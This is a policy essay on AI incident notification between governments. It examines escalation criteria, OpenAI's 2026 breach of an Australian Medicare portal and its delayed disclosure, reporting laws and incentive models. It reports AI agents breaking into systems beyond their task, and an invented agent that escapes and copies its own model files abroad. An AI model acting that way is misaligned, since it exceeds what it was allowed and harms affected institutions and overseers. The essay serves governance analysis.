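# Could compute access and technical assistance induce the leading AI states to report incidents?

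## What an AI incident warning is, and why the leading states hold it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, theft, misuse or unintended behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Some incidents cross borders, because AI systems work over the internet and the people who use or steal them can be anywhere. A government that learns of a cross-border incident early can warn other governments while they still have time to cut a connection or look for an intruder. A notification is a timely warning from one government to another that an incident has happened or is under way.

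Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by choosing each step itself. A mistake in the test set-up lets the agent reach the open internet. It copies its own model files to a rented server in Brazil, and from there breaks into the patient records of a hospital group in Portugal. The company's engineers see the outgoing traffic in their logs that evening, while the hospital's staff notice only that their system has become slow. The United States is the home state, where the system's developer is based. Portugal and Brazil are affected states, whose people, networks or institutions the incident reaches, although nobody in Brazil has lost anything yet. A notification would be a message that night from the US government to the Portuguese and Brazilian governments, with the network addresses to block. This case is invented, but Australia said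 in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American public broadcaster VOA.

Notification between governments differs from the reports that companies make to their own regulators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, defines incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as a formal message from a company to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. A warning to a foreign government usually depends on such a report, because the company has to inform its home state before that state can inform others, and the information can be held up at either step. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident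 channel the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and only then a threshold for telling each other.

### Which incidents call for a warning

Most AI failures do not concern foreign governments. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for identifying those that do. The team, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, and The Future Society, a policy organisation, chose the criteria from 27 candidates because they recur in the incident rules of other fields such as public health and finance. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, explains them in plainer language. The proposal binds no government, but it gives a usable idea of the events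 at issue.

An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three verdicts. "Escalate" means the response needs international coordination, "alert" means other states should get information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor? | If not, discard |
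| 2. Scope | Does existing law exempt this kind of incident, for example military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model files leak, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate before anyone has confirmed harm |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? | If so, judge them together |
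| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | Escalate if criterion 6 also holds |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment need several countries? | Escalate with severe harm, otherwise alert |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others? | Counts separately from severity |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share? | Alert |

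In the invented case, the assessment would stop at criterion 3. AI caused the break-in, no military exemption applies, and the developer has lost a copy of its model and control over it. The verdict is "escalate", although nobody yet knows whether the intruder altered any patient records. If the agent had found the hole in the test set-up and stopped there, the assessor would have gone on to criterion 8 and sent an alert if other companies used the same set-up.

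Criterion 3 matters most for early warning, and Gomez and colleagues defend it on three grounds. The time for useful action is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single actor can see both the danger and the damage. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. AI law mostly requires reports only after harm occurs. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI developers, treats the theft of a model's files as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The EU's AI Act has the same limit for most reports. A company can therefore know for days that its model has been stolen before either law requires it to tell anyone.

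The team tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The clearest success was a spying campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries. It met criterion 3 immediately. The discarded cases better show the scheme's limits. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the Indian authorities broke up. It failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Yet the cause of an incident will often be uncertain during the hours when a warning would help most. Reported Israeli use of AI to choose bombing targets failed the second criterion, since existing rules tend to exempt military systems. An accident with a military AI agent could be discarded for the same reason, however many countries it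 affected.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. Gomez and colleagues concede that other assessors might have judged differently, and one of their own results supports this. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The paper counts this as a success for criterion 4, because the images together reached a severity that no single image had. It also reports that the incident got no higher than level 3 in any one category of harm, and that the scheme has no way to add categories up. These findings are hard to reconcile, so the verdict of "escalate" seems to rest on the assessors' sense that the harm was grave.

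Some harms do not fit a scheme of this kind. OpenAI has reported that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no start or end and is always international. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to watch its rate, as banks do with fraud losses, and to react when the rate jumps. Timely warning is mainly an issue for sudden events, such as an escaped agent or a stolen model.

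Developers and outside researchers also differ over near misses. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary exchange, because it argues that broad reporting duties would make important signals harder to spot and companies more guarded. Its members are the companies that would have to report, which calls for some caution about the argument but doesn't refute it. Under criterion 8 a near miss leads only to an alert, a fairly mild form of information sharing, so a compromise looks possible.

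### Who knows first

In the invented case, the company knew before the hospital did. Gomez and colleagues found that this is the usual order and call it detection asymmetry. While an incident is still only a danger, the developer has nearly all the evidence and the least institutional incentive to report it. In the spying campaign, for example, Anthropic detected the intruders and disrupted their work.

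The developer's own government is best placed to obtain that evidence because it has direct power over the company's staff, premises and records, whereas a foreign government has to ask. Saying that a state "holds" the warning is shorthand for being best placed to obtain it. The state may know nothing until the company tells it, so an offer that persuades the government will still fail if the company keeps quiet.

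A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies build the most capable AI systems. In 2026, these are the United States and China. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes the two as the makers of the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind. Every other country is a non-frontier state, even the United Kingdom, which has a government institute that tests frontier models.

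Counts of new models show the same pattern. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea had five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies made more than 90 per cent of the notable models that year. The figures are not a complete count, because they rest on a list hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI, which chooses models for their technical advance, historical importance or citations. If anything, they probably overstate the smaller producers' position, because a model can be notable without being near the frontier.

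Judged by capability alone, the group is even smaller. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index, and every model that led this index between 2023 and December 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. On a strict reading, the United States would be the only frontier state. The case for including China is that seven months is a short lag. A Chinese model could typically do by August whatever an American model could do in January, including dangerous things.

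The chips are spread even less evenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI separately estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Private firms own most of the American share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

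### What other states could offer

An inducement is a benefit that a state receives, or can expect, if it notifies, as distinct from a penalty for keeping silent. There are four candidates when the home state is a frontier state. The first is compute, meaning chips or data-centre time that other countries would supply free or on good terms. The second is model access, which would let the home state's experts use or examine capable models that they could not otherwise reach. The third is help with containment, in which foreign authorities would work to stop the AI system and remove what it has left behind, for instance by seizing servers and blocking traffic. The fourth is a joint investigation, in which specialists from several countries would examine the logs and damaged machines together and agree on a cause. This could protect the home state from suspicion that it had mounted an attack.

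Benefits of this general kind have secured cooperation before, in the sharing of dangerous viruses. The influenza agreement under the World Health Organization linked the sharing of virus samples, which poorer states held, to access to vaccines, which richer states held. With AI, the states that learn first of the worst incidents are largely the same ones that have most of the compute, the strongest models and the people who understand them. Countries such as Brazil and Portugal are therefore unlikely to obtain a warning from the United States by offering it chips.

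Earlier proposals to trade AI benefits for good conduct avoided this difficulty because they were meant for other recipients. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would bring advanced AI to countries without it. They added, more speculatively, that shared access "could incentivize participation in a governance regime". That incentive is plausible for a country without frontier models, but far weaker for one that exports them. China is a partial exception because it is short of advanced chips, but the country with the most compute to spare is the United States, its chief rival.

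Two kinds of incident do not fit this pattern and give other states something to bargain with. In the first, containment depends on foreign action. In the invented case, the company can shut down the agent in California, but the copy in Brazil keeps running. American officials have no authority to switch off a server there, so they need the Brazilian authorities to do it. No amount of domestic compute can replace that help, and the home state cannot get it without explaining what has happened.

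Other incidents come to light first in non-frontier states. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see what they do with it. Epoch AI estimates that these models have lagged the best by an average of four months since January 2026. Developers also miss some misuse that involves their own products. Gomez and Machado point to state influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems and that only intelligence services and investigative journalists uncovered. One of these was the Pravda network, more than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence, which planted propaganda where AI companies collect their training text. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. The government that discovers such an incident may have no frontier developer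 of its own, so compute and model access that would be of little use to Washington could be valuable to it.

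## How a warning reaches the affected country: the Australian case of 2026

Before a warning can do any good, it has to pass through four steps:

1. The developer detects the incident.
2. The developer's home state learns of it.
3. Someone decides to tell the affected state.
4. The message reaches a person there who can act on it.

An inducement to a government can only affect its decision to report an incident. Offering chips to Washington would not help a company's engineers notice an escaped agent, or make anyone in the affected country check an inbox more often. How much an inducement could achieve therefore depends on where warnings are delayed. In June 2026 an agent of the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government health portal. The Australian government has since released much of the correspondence, which gives a rare chance to see where the delays occurred.

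### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then took public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so press reports give both dates.

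The harm was small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information, according to *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to get past the portal's defences.

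OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, a review the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Hugging Face, an American company unconnected to the Australian breach, had noticed the July attack itself. If it hadn't, the evidence of the Australian breach might have gone unnoticed in OpenAI's logs for much longer.

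Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The company described a "security vulnerability", said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. The agency's security team checked the inbox once a day and opened the message on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The following Monday the team began testing whether the weakness was real, and on Tuesday it confirmed that it was.

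The news then moved slowly through the government. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, heard on 17 September, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* reported. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Gallagher said the government became confident that it knew what the agent had done only after a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later.

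| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the incident | OpenAI recorded it by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| The home state learns of it | Unclear | Unknown |
| Someone decides to tell the affected state | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The message reaches a person who can act | Security staff read it on 11 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email | 36 hours to nine days |

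Detection took more than half of the 92 days between the breach and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office, and no offer of compute to the United States would have shortened it. Inducements would not have removed the last nine days either, because that delay was within Australia. A shared contact point staffed at night would have saved most of those days at very little cost. Inducements could at most have shortened the remaining month or so, a third of the total, when someone knew of the breach but had not yet told Australia.

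An inducement offered to Washington could have affected that month only if the US government knew of the breach. OpenAI wrote directly to Services Australia, and the Associated Press report on Albanese's announcement mentions no American official. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had told any US agency by then.

The delay might have done much more harm. Whatever weakness the agent found in June was still there in September, and other intruders could have found it too. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the time attackers take to use a weakness after its discovery had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. These are a politician's round numbers, reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. But if they are even roughly right, the 36 hours that the email went unread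 would alone have been too long in a serious case.

### Why OpenAI waited

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He told the committee that he now thought this was a mistake and that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

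His explanation is plausible. A company that warns a foreign government within hours may be wrong about what its agent did, and a retraction would embarrass both sides. But waiting also benefits the company by delaying bad publicity, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive counted. The government's rapid review of the incident might help, but the government has published only the recommendations, not the findings.

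Kwon's further reason was that the company had no rule to follow. "We were trying to come up with a standard to apply," he said, according to a Reuters account of the hearing in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying authorities was at their own discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

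Information also moved slowly inside OpenAI. Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, the chief executive, in early September, about three weeks after the security team had recorded the agent's breach of Australian government systems. Altman did not mention the breach. According to Kwon, he did not know about it, although others in the company did. A home state that relies on conversations with company leaders can therefore easily miss an incident too.

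Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was checking tests by its agents as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). In the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, as The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reported. The 48 hours presumably run from when OpenAI discovered the breach. Even so, this is a large improvement on 29 days, and it happened without any payment to a government. Public anger and the prospect of new rules seem to have been enough, at least during the inquiry.

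OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search for older incidents, with around 7,000 processors working through about 50 petabytes of data. By the time of the hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had acted against their users' intentions. This is OpenAI's own count, and it does not separate attempts from successful break-ins or governments from private bodies. Some of the attempts failed, including those in May to get into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and Data USA, a site that presents US government statistics. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, identified incidents of this kind independently, so the developer is not always the only party with evidence.

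The 100 notices are the closest thing so far to a routine system of AI incident warnings. A company sent them to the affected organisations, and no government had to decide anything. This may be the quickest route for a single break-in, but it works less well when several organisations in one country are affected, because each sees only its own part. In Australia the recipient was a government agency, and the news still took nine days to reach the national coordinator. A private hospital or a university might never pass it on. These notices also don't help when the developer does not know whom its system will reach next. A warning from one government to another would be worth most in that situation, because the receiving government can alert a whole sector.

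Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Albanese has asked the government's inquiry to find out why the country's security agencies missed it. An affected state therefore cannot count on its own defences to detect an incident like this one if no warning comes.

### Australia's planned reporting law

Australia's response mostly bypasses the US government and aims to make foreign developers report directly to Canberra. On 10 November Albanese released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. He presented them as mandatory reporting, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a duty to report "immediately" when models go rogue. The recommendations are more weakly worded, and call on the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting",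 according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks incidents with AI agents. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The government has also promised national AI standards by the end of 2026, which are supposed to set out how companies must notify the government. It has not yet decided the length of the reporting period.

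The parliamentary committee went further. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that its early advice, in a letter of 12 October, was to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report findings and incidents. The final report came out in late November with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists clear reporting deadlines among them, along with outside evaluators who would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Such evaluators could shorten the two longest delays in the Medicare case, because they might notice an incident that the company had overlooked, and the company would no longer decide alone whether to disclose it. But a developer that trains its models in California is beyond the reach of Australian inspectors. The committee suggests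 that such companies could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, though this would probably need the American institute's cooperation.

The committee also wants to make reporting safer for companies by barring regulators from using the information in a compulsory report about unauthorised activity to impose a penalty. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The rapid review proposed a similar protection, modelled on the "limited use" protection already in Australian law. This is also an inducement, but Australia would offer it to the company, which held the information in the Medicare case. It would cost taxpayers almost nothing.

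The government's other plans could weaken it. The review asks officials to explore a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A company that reports promptly might then supply the first evidence against itself, and it is not yet clear whether the protection would extend to criminal cases.

None of this is law as of early December 2026, so an AI developer whose agent breaks into an Australian system is in much the same legal position as OpenAI was in August. Once there is a duty, its force will depend on what a company has to lose in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic have much to lose because both are waiting for approval of large data centres there. A developer with no Australian business could ignore the deadline, and a smaller country that copied the law would have less leverage. Governments without such leverage will still depend on what the developer's home state knows.

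### Which developers must tell their own government

As of October 2026, no federal system in the United States generally obliged AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight, when they discovered it, according to Reuters. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require such reports. Unless a narrower rule applies, an American company that learns its agent has broken into a foreign ministry therefore need not tell the US government.

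California has come closest to filling the gap. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach almost certainly fell outside the 15-day rule, because nobody was hurt and there was no prospect of a catastrophe. Had the rule applied, the report would have been due around 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia, but it would have gone to a state office that does not conduct foreign relations. That office may pass reports to the federal government, but the statute does not require it to.

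New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its reports also go to the state rather than to the affected country.

The EU's AI Act applies directly to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office might therefore receive a report from an American company that the US government never sees. But the duty mostly begins only once serious harm has occurred, so a quiet theft of statistics by an unreleased model, on a server outside Europe, would probably not have to be reported.

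China has the shortest deadlines. Under measures that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, brought into force in November 2025, network operators must report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. But these rules were designed for the victims of an attack, so they require operators to report damage to their own networks. A Chinese developer whose agent had damaged someone else's network abroad would have no obvious duty to report it under these rules, although the authorities have other ways to get information from a company.

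None of these laws covers events like the one in Australia, in which an agent does limited damage in another country and the developer finds out from its own logs. The gap matters for early warning because a minor break-in may be the first sign of a fault that will later cause a serious one. Triolo's point about domestic reporting rules therefore applies to warnings for every country, not only those between the United States and China.

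Foreign governments could still try to influence this earlier stage by making an offer to the United States conditional on a federal reporting law, rather than on a warning about a particular incident. This bargain would be slower and harder to strike, because Congress would have to pass the law, and the officials who want foreign help in a crisis do not control Congress. But unlike an offer made in exchange for a single warning, a law would continue to produce information after the first incident.

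## When a government gains by reporting

Suppose that, in the invented case, the company in California tells a federal agency about its escaped agent that same evening, in time for US officials to warn Portugal and Brazil. The officials then have to decide whether to do so. A simple model can illustrate what would push them either way and how large an inducement would have to be. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

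### A model of the decision

R is everything the home state loses by telling other governments about the incident. A is the harm averted by the outside help that reporting brings, and S is what other states give in return for the report. The home state's net gain from reporting is A + S − R.

A state that conceals the incident loses nothing if the incident stays secret. But with probability p, the incident comes out anyway, through a leak, a victim abroad or an independent researcher. The state then still suffers the loss R, plus an extra loss, K, for being caught concealing the incident. In the model, outside help then comes too late to be useful. The expected loss from concealment is p(R + K).

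Reporting pays when its result is at least as good as the average result of concealment, that is, when A + S − R ≥ −p(R + K). Solving for S gives the smallest payment that would change the government's mind:

S ≥ (1 − p)R − pK − A

Let R be 100, K 50, p 0.3 and A 10. Reporting costs the state 100 but brings help worth 10, so the net cost is 90. Concealment costs 0.3 × (100 + 50), or 45, on average. Other states would have to provide the difference of 45. The table shows how these results change when R or p changes while K and A stay the same.

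| Cost of reporting (R) | Chance of exposure (p) | Smallest payment that works (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.7 | −15, so no payment is needed |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 675 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 255 |

The inducement a state needs to report an incident rises steeply with what it has at stake. When R grows tenfold, the inducement must grow fifteenfold, because K and A no longer offset much of R. K and A would probably also be larger in a graver incident, so the true increase may be smaller. Even so, an inducement that would get a state to report a minor data breach is unlikely to get it to report the theft of a frontier model.

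With R at 100, the government gains by reporting even without payment if the chance of exposure exceeds 60 per cent. Other states could therefore spend their money on finding incidents, for example by funding independent research groups like Transluce. Better detection would also affect the decision about every later incident, while a payment buys only one warning. With R at 1,000, however, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 94 per cent, and monitoring of private companies' systems is unlikely to be that good.

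### What a frontier state loses by reporting

For a frontier state, R has several parts. A full account of an escape could reveal secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do or how American intelligence noticed the traffic in Brazil. It could invite restrictions on the company's products, or a refusal to approve its data centres abroad. A rival could learn of a weakness to exploit, or win customers from the company. The account would also embarrass the government at home and abroad, and victims might bring legal claims.

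The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied the first of these costs in other fields. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, a draft chapter of their book, they describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state has information that would help enforce an international rule, but releasing it widely would let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the state. They call this harm "adaptation costs". An enemy who learns how a spy agency gets its information, for instance, can close off the source. In 1978, the United States faced this dilemma when it had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop Pakistan, but they kept the evidence to themselves.

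Company secrets create the same difficulty. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to hand over its shipbuilders' cost data, saying that competitors would benefit. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting real secrets or hiding a breach of the rules. A government that withheld an AI company's logs would raise the same suspicion.

Carnegie and Carson mostly discuss evidence about other states' violations, but they note that the informed state can also be the violator. Their argument therefore extends to a government that learns of an incident at one of its own companies. However, an urgent warning may need only the network addresses to block, while a court or trade panel needs detailed proof. The dilemma should be milder on the first night than in the following weeks, when other governments ask how the agent escaped. But a very short warning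 from a rival may not convince anyone, because, as Carnegie and Carson point out, recipients suspect manipulation when a claim comes without sources.

Better detection also does little to make a government willing to give away its secrets. The simple model assumes that exposure by outsiders harms a state as much as its own report would, but a journalist who discovers a break-in won't necessarily discover how the company's security works. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of R come from secrets that only a full report would reveal. The necessary payment then rises from 45 to 57 at a 30 per cent chance of exposure, and from zero to 13 at 70 per cent.

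A confidential channel could reduce that part of the cost. Carnegie and Carson compare an international organisation that can keep secrets with a bank vault. The World Trade Organization used stand-alone computers and a fixed list of readers to protect company data in the dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus. If such a channel protected all the secrets in the example, the payment at a 30 per cent chance of exposure would fall to 17.

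There is suggestive evidence for this remedy. *Scared to Share* (Carnegie and Carson 2023) compared 53 international organisations and found that those with systems for confidential information scored about 0.18 higher on a performance scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for size, age and independence. The data all come from around 2017, so better organisations may simply be more likely to set up such systems. Carnegie and Carson also note that secrecy protects the details but does not make a state share a conclusion that will itself harm it. If Washington mainly fears that Portugal will ban an American product, keeping the technical logs confidential will not help much.

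### What disease outbreaks show

Governments have faced a similar choice for decades over whether to report outbreaks of infectious disease. A report can bring doctors and vaccines, but it can also lead other countries to stop trade and travel. In *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) modelled this choice as a signalling game, in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and other countries draw conclusions from what it does. They reached three results, two of which are counterintuitive.

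Some trade sanctions encourage reporting. If other countries already restrict trade because they fear an undetected outbreak, a country that stays silent loses trade too, so reporting makes less difference. In the illustrative model, if a silent state loses 20 through general suspicion even when its incident stays secret, the payment needed to induce reporting falls from 45 to 31. Foreign distrust of American AI could have the same effect, and a government might then want to report partly to show that it had nothing to hide.

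Better tests can discourage reporting. An uncertain finding may lead to mild restrictions, but a reliable one leaves other countries in no doubt, so the reporting state loses more trade. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, an earlier plain-language article by the two economists in Resources, adds that clearer signals also help a country obtain medical aid but can reduce its incentive to look for outbreaks. A weaker incentive to look could be a serious problem with AI. OpenAI found the Australian breach only because it searched its old logs. A government or company that expected heavy losses from each discovery might not search at all. The simple model leaves this possibility out because it assumes the state already knows of the incident.

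Informal surveillance, such as news reports and rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure because it raises the chance that an outbreak becomes known whatever the government does. The claim that detection can replace payment is therefore strongest for detection by outsiders. Better monitoring within a country helps only if its government has a reason to report the findings.

#### Meningitis in Africa

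The most direct test of whether rewarding governments increases reporting comes from meningitis. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports from 54 African countries to the World Health Organization (WHO). Two changes had altered the consequences of reporting. After an outbreak at the Hajj in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported cases risked closer checks on their citizens. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their weekly cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

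During the period of the Saudi requirement, the share of countries reporting any meningitis cases fell by about five percentage points a year. Once vaccine supply depended on reporting, the share rose by about six points a year. Reporting of measles, which neither policy covered, did not change in a similar way. When the team compared meningitis directly with measles, the rise remained clear, but the evidence for the earlier fall was weaker.

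Both effects were concentrated in countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 outbreak-prone countries that had reported about four and a half times as many cases on average. The team suggests that a country with a history of large outbreaks could not credibly claim to have none. In the illustrative model's terms, p was already high there, so incentives made less difference. Frontier states seem more like the countries outside the belt, because an incident recorded only in a company's logs is easy to hide. This is some reason to think inducements could influence them.

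The study is limited as evidence about timely warnings because it records only whether a country reported any cases in a year. A report that arrives months late counts as much as one that arrives in a day. The WHO also introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine scheme, which could explain some of the rise in reporting. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that the method should have had most effect inside the belt, whereas reporting rose more outside it, but they accept that an observational study cannot prove causation. Many recipients also needed the aid and could not easily afford it themselves, which is not true of the United States and compute.

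Payment may also affect whether a country looks for outbreaks. In its summary of this research, One Health Trust (2011), a public health organisation, warned that subsidies conditional on reporting could give countries a further reason to cut back surveillance. Laxminarayan and colleagues, by contrast, credit the meningitis vaccine scheme with speeding up improvements in surveillance in Africa, though this is one disease in one region.

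#### Restrictions and outside alerts

Other countries could also reduce what a government loses by reporting if they promised not to overreact. If restrictions made up 60 of the 100 units of R, a reliable promise to impose none would cut the necessary compensation from 45 to 3. But such promises are hard to believe. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that states conceal outbreaks because others cannot commit themselves to restraint once the news is out. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the WHO advised against trade and travel restrictions, but 47 states imposed them. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) explains this as political cover, since governments wanted to be seen to protect their own people. If a foreign AI agent attacked a country's hospitals, that country's government would feel the same pressure.

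Fear of such restrictions seems to affect when governments report. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, studied the timeliness of outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness, as well as weak capacity, plays a part. A 2026 study, *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, found that field epidemiologists still faced shortages of staff and laboratory tests, along with political and bureaucratic obstacles to passing on reports.

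A change in the WHO's powers helps test whether outside detection can replace rewards in getting governments to report. In late November 2002, a media-monitoring network alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China, which was an early sign of SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease. The Chinese government dismissed a request for information, and the WHO did not issue its first global alert until 12 March 2003. Under the rules of the time, it could not publicize an outbreak without the affected country's consent. Revised rules, in force since June 2007, let it do so when the danger is great enough.

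*Empowered by Information*, a working paper by Ge (2025), models how this power changes a government's choice. In the model, other countries respond to a confirmed severe outbreak with aid of (1 + α)/γ and bans of (1 − α)/λ. Here α, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the outbreak country is tied to them, and γ and λ reflect how burdensome aid and bans are for them. A closely tied country can expect much aid and few bans, because a ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. It therefore reports whether or not the WHO can publish. An isolated country can expect mostly bans, so it conceals the outbreak unless it thinks the WHO will publish anyway.

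Consistent with this account, reports rose after the reform for countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not for countries distant from China or Russia. Ge counts Disease Outbreak News items, which the WHO itself publishes, so some of the increase could reflect the WHO's new freedom rather than greater openness by governments. Ge does not discuss AI, but the argument suggests that outside detection would influence China more than the United States. China could expect more restrictions and less help from Western countries, so it has more reason to conceal incidents. American allies depend on American AI companies and would find a ban expensive.

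Even a high chance of exposure doesn't guarantee a prompt report. The WHO spotted online reports of the first COVID-19 cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them. By the next day it still had no official notification, although the rules required one within 24 hours, according to BBC News (2021). The illustrative model lets a government only report or conceal, but a real government can also wait. It may do so to prepare its explanation or in the hope that the problem goes away, even if the news is certain to come out. An inducement for timely warnings should therefore lose value with each day of delay.

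### Payment, help and membership

The meningitis vaccine was mostly useful to a country that had an outbreak. Help of this kind, which would include seizing the server in Brazil, enters the model as A. A government would want chips whether or not anything had gone wrong, so they enter as S. A unit of either has the same effect in the model, but in practice an offer of chips could tempt a government to report trivial faults or to care less about preventing them, while nobody gains by inventing an incident to have a server seized. Help also tends to be worth more in a graver incident, when a government loses more by reporting.

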